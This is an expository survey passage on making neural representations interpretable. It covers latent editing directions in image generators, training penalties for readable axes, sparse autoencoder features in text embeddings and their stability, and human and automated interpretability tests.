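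Their example of a ball on a field shows that even a uniquely determined code may not match human concepts. One can describe the ball's position by its x and y coordinates or by its distance and angle from the centre, and both descriptions satisfy the right-angle condition. On a rectangular field, every combination of x and y can occur, but the greatest distances are possible only towards the corners, so x and y fit the assumptions better. By the same reasoning, distance and angle would seem to fit better on a round field. The shape of the field therefore determines the code, whichever description people find more natural.

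### Finding directions for editing images

Researchers working with large image generators usually leave the axes as they are and look for useful directions after training. Many early studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a random vector into an image and a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training the generator against this second network makes its images more realistic.

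One way to find directions that match human concepts is to use labels. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. Researchers score generated faces for the attribute, fit the boundary to the scores, and then edit a face by moving its vector at right angles to the boundary.

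These edits often spill over into other attributes. Suppose that the direction for age is (1, 0) and the direction for glasses is (0.6, 0.8). One step towards glasses then also moves the face 0.6 steps towards old age. The dot product of the two directions, 0.6, measures their entanglement. Subtracting the shared part gives

(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

which adds glasses without changing the age score. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a longer account of the method, notes that this doesn't work well if two attributes share the same subspace. The correction also covers only attributes that someone thought to label.

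*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions in latent space without using labels. For the image generator StyleGAN, the method passes many random vectors through the first part of the network and applies principal component analysis to the results (*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, 2025). Moving along a component in selected layers changed attributes such as viewpoint, age, lighting or time of day. Many of these edits resembled ones that earlier researchers had found with labels. But people still have to look at the images and name each direction, and a direction that captures a lot of variation may combine several concepts.

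Useful directions are harder to find in diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs. These models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, so no single vector determines the image in one pass. According to *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), Kwon and colleagues found useful directions in the vectors from the narrow middle part of the denoising network. Park and colleagues later used these to find directions in the noisy image itself. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives directions from the network's weights alone.

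According to *SCALEX* (2025), people still have to inspect and name the directions found by methods that don't use labels. Editing the vectors of the text prompt instead gives each direction a name from the start, but *SCALEX* notes that these directions mostly reflect patterns in language and reveal little about the image model's own latent space. A successful edit of the word "old" is therefore weak evidence that the image model has a clean direction for age.

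Text-based editing isn't fully solved either. *SAEdit* (2025) says that making gradual edits without side effects is a major challenge, and uses a sparse autoencoder on the text embeddings to find cleaner directions. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) works with generators that build images piece by piece. It learns two directions from a single image, one for a concept's general category and one for its specific appearance, but there are no correct directions to compare them with.

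### Building readable axes in during training

Another approach is to decide before training where a concept should go. In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a tiny autoencoder compressed colours into four numbers while a penalty pulled red towards a fixed point. The labels were deliberately unreliable, with pure red labelled "red" only about half the time. Red still ended up where intended, and the other bright colours formed a colour wheel with it around a circle.

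Fixing red may have done little more than set the circle's rotation, although the post suggests that fixing this single concept organised the rest. Other penalties pushed bright colours into a plane, gave all vectors roughly equal length and kept different colours apart, which together already favour a circle. A run without red fixed would have tested whether those penalties were enough to produce one.

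Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, don't choose any concepts in advance. Their method, COH, uses ideas from topology, the study of shapes that survive stretching, to make each axis respond to inputs that lie close together. All activations must be zero or positive. For axis j, let Mᵢⱼ be its activation on input i, and give each input the weight

vᵢ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σₖ Mₖⱼ²

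The method finds the weighted average of the inputs' vectors and penalises their weighted squared distance from it (the variance). If an axis responds equally to two words, the variance is 0.25 when the words are at positions 1 and 2 on a line, and 16 when they are at positions 1 and 9. A sparsity penalty would be the same in both cases, because it limits how many inputs activate an axis but not which ones. COH applies the same idea to the axes that each input activates, and further terms encourage every input to have an axis that describes it well.

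Gaukstad and colleagues tested COH on the word embeddings of a small language model with 2,000 words and 256 axes. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 the ten words with the highest activations on each axis and asked whether all ten belonged to a common category. Over five runs, Claude judged an average of 87.6 axes interpretable, compared with zero for a model with non-negative embeddings but no COH penalty.

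That is a large difference, but the 81 readable axes cover far fewer than 81 distinct concepts. Eleven of them stand for numbers and eight for years, and many others have labels similar to one another, such as "past action verbs". The baseline scored zero partly because the test was strict. One baseline axis had Scotland, Australia, Wales and other places among its top ten words, but failed because the list also included "moving" and "located". Claude also saw only the top ten words for each axis, so nobody knows whether its labels would predict an axis's activation on other words.

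In another test, Gaukstad and colleagues counted the axes whose top 20 words overlapped by more than half with a group of neighbouring words in an ordinary embedding. COH averaged 77.4 such axes, compared with 1.0 for the baseline. The test doesn't rely on Claude's judgement, but it measures something close to what COH directly rewards.

Gaukstad and colleagues also report that training can lower the penalty without making any axis more readable. COH divides its variances by the squared average distance between points so that shrinking the embedding doesn't help. But training can split the vocabulary into two groups, such as verbs and everything else, and push them apart. If the variance within a group stays at 1 while the average distance grows from 2 to 10, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.01. To prevent this, they also compute the penalty within small neighbourhoods of 128 words and 32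 axes. The penalty can also move the words to fit the axes instead of the axes to fit the words, so they reduced the weight of the terms responsible to a tenth.

The same penalty can lead to different kinds of axes, even when the model satisfies it as intended. When Gaukstad and colleagues trained autoencoders on rotated images of the digits 3 and 7, some runs gave each digit its own circle of angles. Others merged both digits into one circle, which encoded the angle but not the digit. Both arrangements satisfied COH about equally well. Adding a sparsity penalty made the runs consistently separate the digits.

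### What do readable axes cost?

Making axes readable usually lowers accuracy, though in small experiments the loss can be slight. The language model with COH predicted 52.4 per cent of hidden words correctly, against 53.3 per cent for the non-negative baseline and 52.9 per cent for an ordinary embedding. Each pass through the training data took about twice as long. For the rotated digits, adding sparsity to COH raised the reconstruction error from 0.009 to 0.014.

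In a β-VAE, the training objective penalizes information in the latent code, so a larger β leaves the decoder with less information for reconstructing the input. Burgess and colleagues report that larger values of β often worsen reconstructions, and they propose gradually raising the limit on information during training to reduce this effect. Simon and colleagues saw no such decline with their right-angle constraint, as their models fitted the synthetic data about equally well with and without it. But they describe enforcing the constraint efficiently in high-dimensional networks as an open problem, and Gaukstad and colleagues also leave larger networks to future work.

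## Can an embedding be split into features that have names?

Researchers can split many embeddings into features with usable names without retraining the network or labeling data. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers still disagree about whether those directions are parts of the embedding or by-products of the method.

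### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, an SAE has a middle layer much wider than its input, but allows only a few of that layer's numbers to differ from zero. For an embedding h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. One row of the encoder matrix W_e reads that feature from the embedding. The matching column of the decoder matrix W_d, which has length 1, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

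|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the dictionary can hold more features than the embedding has dimensions, it can in principle undo superposition.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: prices at (1, 0), the 1960s at (0, 1) and fashion at (−0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the embedding and the feature's direction, with no added constants. A text at (3, 2) then scores 3 for prices, 2 for the 1960s and −0.2 for fashion, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), which matches the embedding exactly, so we can read it as "prices, and a bit less strongly the 1960s".

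The sparsity penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. Many recent SAEs therefore replace it with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the example above keeps only prices, and the reconstruction (3, 0) has a squared error of 4. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of texts, so a complicated text can use more features than a simple one.

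Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, did this with real text embeddings. They took a search model called SimLM, embedded about 8.8 million web passages and half a million search queries, and trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32 times as many features as the embedding has dimensions. One passage lists American incomes and house prices in the 1960s. These were its five strongest features when the dictionary allowed an average of 32 per text:

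| What the label describes | Strength |
|---|---|
| Financial and social benchmarks of 1960 | 5.80 |
| Income in financial and economic contexts | 1.62 |
| Culture and fashion in the 1960s and 70s | 1.58 |
| The definition and causes of inflation | 1.44 |
| Year-by-year salary trends | 1.35 |

Park and colleagues multiplied each strength by a weight that is larger for rarer features, because features active on many passages tend to be vague. All five labels fit the passage, including fashion, which the title mentions.

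### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers usually collect texts on which the feature is active and ask a language model what the texts have in common. Park and colleagues used the passages with the strongest activations. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, so the label depends less on extreme cases.

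A second language model can then test the label. In a detection test, the model is given the label and a mix of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, some words in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. Both tests check the label against examples where the feature is inactive as well as examples where it is active.

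Park and colleagues used a test that needs no label. They mixed nine passages that strongly activate a feature with one that doesn't activate it at all, and asked a language model to find the odd one out. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time for the dictionary with 32 active features per text and 76 per cent for the one with 128, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Allowing more active features therefore made them less consistent, but it also preserved more of the embedding. When the researchers searched with the reconstructions instead of the original vectors, they kept 80 per cent of SimLM's score on a standard search test with 32 active features, and 90 per cent with 128.

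Park and colleagues also gave people only the feature labels and strengths for a passage, and the participants picked the passage out of ten candidates 94 per cent of the time. The other nine were chosen at random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

### Searching and comparing texts with named features

Once a text has been reduced to a short list of features, a search engine can treat the features as words. BM25, the classic formula for searching by words, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and less to each repeat of a word. Park and colleagues applied a version of it to their features. They scored each query 1 if the right passage came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, with 0 if it wasn't in the top ten.

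The features averaged 0.368, compared with 0.183 for ordinary BM25 and 0.340 for SPLADE, a neural method trained specifically to produce weighted word lists for search. The original SimLM embeddings scored higher, at 0.411. The features helped most when the query and the passage used different words. In a query about when a pregnant woman's "womb" rises, for example, the right passage used "uterus", and the two matched on features for uterine anatomy and the stages of pregnancy. The method had the advantage that its dictionary was trained on the same collection of passages that it later searched.

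Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, removed that advantage by training their dictionaries on general web text. They also worked one step earlier in the network, splitting each token's vector into 16 features rather than splitting the finished embedding. They then added up the features over the whole text, took square roots and applied BM25. The table gives average ranking scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 15 search datasets.

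| Search model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The small gain for Nomic may not mean much, because Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25 to each dataset. The gain for Contriever is more convincing. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to be hard for single embeddings, Contriever's top 20 results included 2.7 per cent of the right documents with its usual embeddings and 51 per cent with the features.

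But the features come from all of Contriever's token vectors, before the network combines them into its usual single embedding of the whole text. Much of the LIMIT result may therefore reflect information that the single embedding never contained. As a control, features from BERT without any training for search scored only 0.245 on the 15 datasets, so BERT's general language training wasn't enough to make its features good for search. Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort the features, and it classed more than half as broad topics such as archaeology, about a third as particular words, and only a tenth as narrow concepts such as buying.

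Jiang and colleagues used features to analyse collections of text. They ran each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B, split the model's token vectors into features using an existing dictionary of 65,536, and kept each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. This gave each text an embedding with a label on almost every axis, which they tried on four tasks.

- **Comparing collections.** They counted how often each feature occurred in answers from different chatbots. Grok-4, for example, clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models did. Asking a language model to find such differences directly cost two to eight times as much and turned up smaller ones.
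- **Finding odd correlations.** They hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the patterns, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only for some orderings of the texts.
- **Grouping.** Ordinary embeddings sorted solutions to maths problems by subject, such as money or time. With only the features about reasoning, the solutions fell into groups by style, for example those that proceed by "first" and "then". These groups were less clear-cut. A language model that saw only the group descriptions put 55 to 75 per cent of solutions in the right group, compared with 42 to 98 per cent for the ordinary groups.
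- **Searching by property.** For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, and the features returned a text that was stuck in one.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a feature for hope in the answers, because answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even for coding problems.

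For this kind of work, a label only has to describe the texts correctly. Whether Llama uses the same features is a separate question, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They distinguish four achievements: recovering real structure, describing a feature well enough to predict when it will be active, explaining a computation the model performs, and being useful for a task. A dictionary can achieve one without the others. The search results above are evidence of usefulness, and the label tests are evidence of good descriptions. The main objections to SAEs concern recovery and explanation.

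### Would another dictionary find the same features?

If a dictionary recovers features that are really there, training it again from a different random start should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random start, keeping the network, the data and the data order the same. They paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between its encoder vectors and between its decoder vectors. They found that 42 per cent of features were shared for a small language model with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000.

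Many of the features without a partner had good names. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label passed the detection test with a score of 0.865, but the second dictionary had no similar feature. Even after nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had appeared in no other. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the space, and they doubt that a single correct list of features exists. Older SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than top-k ones.

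The missing features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation much more often. They then compared the effect of deleting stable features from the reconstructions with that of deleting four times as many unstable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Deleting the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

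They also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the space, even though the individual directions differ. The circle of months shows how this can happen. A dictionary with directions for January, May and September can rebuild every month from at most two of them, and so can one with directions for March, July and November. Both describe the circle equally well, but their closest directions have a cosine of only 0.5, so by the usual test they share no features.

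Researchers can also test recovery on artificial data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made vectors of 100 numbers, each by adding up about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. When every feature was equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9 per cent of them, while a BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, top-k found 43 per cent and three other designs found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

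This is a hard test, because with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference in each reading is nearly half as strong as a typical feature. It still proves that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

Sparsity can also distort a feature that the dictionary does find. Suppose the direction for mathematics is (1, 0), the direction for algebra is (0, 1), and a text about algebra, which is also about mathematics, is at (1, 1). A correct description uses both features, with a total strength of 2. But if the dictionary learns (0.71, 0.71) as its algebra direction, it can describe the text with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.41. The mathematics feature is then inactive on texts about algebra, although it is still labelled "mathematics". Researchers call this absorption. In a related problem called splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a smaller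 dictionary's broad feature with several narrow ones.

A label made from texts that activate a feature can't show which similar texts the feature misses. To find these gaps, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. In a dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (only 6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. Human raters agreed that the missed texts resembled the examples. However, Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four-fifths of their sample, mainly rare features and ones that needed a long context. On average, features in larger dictionaries were also active on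 a smaller share of the new texts.

### Do the features beat random and simpler ones?

High scores for labels once seemed to be strong evidence that SAEs work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), learned features consistently outscored the baselines, especially in the early layers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues added a stricter baseline by training SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing.

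For the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores dropped to near chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. As in the probing experiments, random layers preserve cues from the words, so an SAE can still find a feature for "dog" whose label passes the test. But in trained networks, later layers had features that were active on many different words, as we would expect of abstract concepts, while in random networks the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The label score alone is therefore a poor measure of what training contributed, but measuring how varied a feature's words are does show a difference.

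Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest, or let the decoder directions move only a little. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a known property from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts.

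One reason may be that a random direction still picks out nearby vectors, which tend to come from similar texts. The mildest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 still has a perpendicular component of length 0.6 that training can change.

If someone already knows which property they want, simpler methods often do better than an SAE. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, across 32 languages, and scores whether the answer is in that language and how relevant it is. Steering with the difference between the model's average vectors for the target language and for other languages scored 84.5. The score was 42.3 when the difference was computed from SAE features and then decoded.

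The two methods used different layers, 20 and 25, because SAEs were available only for some layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the gap can't be attributed to the features alone. Still, the best SAE method in the comparison was about half as good as a subtraction. Some studies found that SAE features classify texts better than the original vectors do, but according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this advantage disappeared once the probes on the original vectors were equally well designed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe or direction when the target is known, and using an SAE to discover something unexpected. The Tulu-3 case fits this recommendation, because nobody would have trained a probe for hope.

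### A theory of atomic features

The strongest reply to the doubts about recovery came in October 2026, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every embedding is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, and that the features' directions differ enough for the sum to determine which features are active and how strongly. They call these features atoms and ask whether a different list could describe the same embeddings equally well.

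A small example shows why that is difficult. Suppose the atoms are cat at (1, 0), dog at (0.6, 0.8) and horse at (0, 1), and every text is about one animal, so K is 1. Any dictionary that describes each text with a single feature has to include exactly these three directions. Leaving out the dog direction would make the dictionary one feature shorter, but each text about dogs would then need two features instead of one, 0.6 of cat plus 0.8 of horse.

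Their uniqueness theorem, which they also checked by computer, shows that this trade-off is general. If the texts cover every combination of K atoms with enough variety in the atoms' strengths, no other dictionary can describe all the embeddings exactly using fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M features needs to use at least 2K of them at a time. Dictionaries with the same M and K can differ only in the order of their features.

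Real dictionaries are much too small for this theorem to apply directly, and their reconstructions are only approximate. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers that case. It guarantees that a dictionary with room for m features contains a close match for any atom whose frequency exceeds a fixed multiple of the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. As the dictionary grows, that combined frequency falls, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms and still covers the earlier ones. The theorem assumes near-optimal training, the right K, and atoms that don't always occur together.

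The guarantee is weak in practice. If the second most common atom is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, m. Making the dictionary 32 times as large increases the number of guaranteed atoms less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than guaranteed.

The theory predicts that dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share their common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on embeddings from two large models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. When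 features were matched by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.

They also trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, including one from datasets based on Wikipedia and one that excluded them. The dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was usually about 1 per cent and never more than 15, which suggests that similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the overlap. Principal components are a weak baseline, however, because small changes in the data can change the directions of components that account for similar amounts of variation.

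Their most surprising prediction about splitting is that a broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once there is room for both it and the related narrower features. The feature for text beginning with "a" disappeared and returned in this way. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the percentage of examples on which the best "a" feature in a Gemini dictionary was active.

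| Dictionary size | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

At the middle size, the dictionary had features for "ab", "ap" and "as" whose directions each included some of the direction for "a", just as the algebra direction above included mathematics. At the largest size, the broad feature and the narrow ones were separate. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on features per text may cause much of the splitting.

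This only partly answers the complaint that features depend on the size of the dictionary, because Tian and colleagues found larger gaps in larger dictionaries, up to a million features. Peng and colleagues could reply that those dictionaries allowed too few active features, and Tian and colleagues did see slightly smaller gaps when more were allowed. But nobody knows the right number for a real embedding. In one artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a top-k SAE recovered 98 per cent of the true features when k, the number of active features allowed, was 20, but only 23 per cent when k was 50.

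The results also fit what we know about random starts. Common features were more likely to persist in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, and the unstable features Gerasimov and colleagues found were mostly rare. Larger dictionaries contain more rare features, which could be why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between them. But the main experiments vary the dictionary size or the data, and none compares dictionaries that differ only in their random start. They also use finished text embeddings, while the evidence of instability comes from the inner layers of language models.

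Independent random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, so the matches are hard to explain if trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. This argument depends on the dictionaries starting from different weights. Paulo and Belrose raised this issue about an earlier study, which matched features across layers using a popular collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed.

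The theory doesn't address the untrained-network objection. A feature for words beginning with "a" could be common, stable and easy to name in a dictionary for an untrained network, because the regularity is in the text. Repeating the size comparison on a randomised copy of one of the embedding models would show how many of the persistent features depend on training. The matches also don't show that a model uses the features. For search embeddings, the best evidence of use is still Park and colleagues' test with reconstructed vectors, in which the features together preserved 80 to 90 per cent of the search score. The test doesn't identify which individual features the ranking depends on.

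## Can people say what a dimension or feature stands for?

People can often name a feature after seeing its strongest examples, but the name describes the weaker ones much less accurately. For a single dimension of an ordinary word embedding, they usually can't find a common theme. Because people can come up with a name for almost any handful of words or pictures, researchers measure interpretability with tests that have right and wrong answers.

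### Finding the odd word out

The classic test for word vectors is word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort words into themes. A researcher picks one dimension and takes the four words with the highest values on it. A fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of that dimension but ranks in the top tenth of another. Judges see all five in random order and pick the word that doesn't belong. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, give this example:

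naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

The intruder is "identity". A judge who guesses is right 20 per cent of the time, so judges should score about 20 per cent on a dimension without a theme.

The best-known results are dated, because they concern the word vectors of the 2010s. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used an early sparse autoencoder to turn vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 1,000 numbers, most of them zero. They compared these with the original vectors and with sparse vectors from Faruqui and colleagues' method. They tested 300 dimensions of each kind of vector, put each question to three paid workers, and counted the majority's choice.

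| Vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

Workers barely did better than guessing on the original dimensions. Yet all three workers chose the same word on 22 per cent of the questions about GloVe's original dimensions, compared with the 4 per cent expected if they had guessed independently. They evidently saw something in common among the words, but usually not what the dimension had grouped them by. Agreement between people is therefore weak evidence that a dimension has the meaning they see in it.

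Faruqui and colleagues had reported much higher scores two years earlier, of 57 per cent for dense vectors and 71 per cent for their sparse ones. They also used three judges per question, but they tested only the 25 dimensions of each embedding on which the words varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues chose dimensions at random. This difference in selection probably explains much of the gap, although the judges and some of the embeddings differed too.

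Sparse methods add dimensions, so they don't show whether the original space had readable axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) can show this because it only shifts, stretches and rotates the vectors. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, applied it to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors and asked three annotators to find the intruder word for both ends of every axis. On average, the annotators found it 42 per cent of the time for the ICA axes and 31 per cent for the original ones. On the original axes, all three chose the same wrong word more often than they all chose the intruder.

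Most ICA axes have a theme at only one end, which may explain why the ICA score is lower than SPINE's. High values might mean animals, for instance, while the words at the low end have nothing in common. If every axis had one readable end and people could only guess at the other, an overall score of 42 per cent would mean they scored about 64 per cent at the readable ends, which is close to SPINE's result for GloVe.

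Musil and Mareček also tried principal component analysis, with the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge. The resulting axes did slightly worse than the original ones, so rotating the space helps only if the new axes follow the themes in the data. An ordinary embedding contains these themes, but its own axes don't line up with them.

The ICA themes also make sense in combination. In vectors trained on fiction, the top words on one axis were about sound, and those on another were animals. The words with the largest products of their values on the two axes included "growl", "barking", "purr" and "whine". This example is hand-picked, but it tests the labels on words beyond the few that suggested them.

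### Neurons against other directions

An early experiment on images suggested that single neurons were no more meaningful than random directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the test images that most strongly activated a neuron, and then the images that scored highest along a random direction through the same layer. Both kinds of group looked coherent. In a network for handwritten digits, one neuron seemed to respond to diagonal straight strokes, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. They saw the same in AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, and concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than single neurons.

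They judged the images by eye, without a score or a task that people could fail. Even a random direction can have top examples that look alike, as with the random dictionaries described earlier.

Later measurements found that neurons do match human-labelled concepts better than random directions do. *Network dissection*, a 2017 method, compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with parts that people labelled, such as "lamp" or "grass". When *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated AlexNet's representations at random, the match with labelled concepts fell significantly. This fits the earlier point that functions such as ReLU can make a network's axes special.

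Some directions in a layer can be easier to interpret than its individual neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions automatically instead of using human judges. They used another vision network to measure how similar the five images that most activate a direction are to one another. They then grouped a layer's activations into clusters and took the direction of each cluster's centre. These directions scored higher than the layer's neurons.

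The score may favour that method, since clustering groups similar inputs and the score is higher when the top images are similar. Klindt and colleagues compared the automatic approach with people's choices in an earlier experiment and found that the two matched reasonably well only in a network's early layers. They therefore concentrated on an early layer, where the method's advantage over neurons was greatest for colour and smaller for object category.

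In language models, the features that sparse autoencoders find mostly do not match individual neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took a random sample of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and searched earlier layers for the neuron whose activity best matched each one. For 82 per cent of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### Are larger vision models easier to read?

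*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that size alone does not make vision models easier to interpret, even though larger networks have more neurons and less need to store several features in each. The study tested 767 units from nine models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most strongly and nine that activated it most weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing gave 50 per cent. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

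People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, even though one has 89 million weights and GoogLeNet has 6.8 million. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million didn't help either. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried synthetic images, which a program adjusts until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. People did worse with these than with photographs for every model, although the synthetic images seem as if they should isolate what the unit responds to.

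In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in this test. They repeated it for two of the nine models, this time replacing the nine strongest images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored about 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32.

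Participants can use the weakest images to choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If those images show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can choose the other one. The size of this advantage depends on the model, which makes raw scores hard to compare. ResNet-50 originally scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, so the ranking reverses.

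The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points it could have gained over its baseline, or 57.5 per cent. ViT-B/32 gained about 57 per cent of its possible improvement, so the two models are level on this measure. The baseline check shows that the original three-point lead meant little, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret, and it gives no reason to think that scale helps.

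### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that people can't solve by ruling out options, and used them on six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are meant for general reuse. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The researchers kept about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks or practice trials, or took far too long.

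The tests used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. To compare similar features across models, the researchers chose 559 images of different kinds of things. For each model and image, they took the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a simple classifier trained on that model's vectors. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

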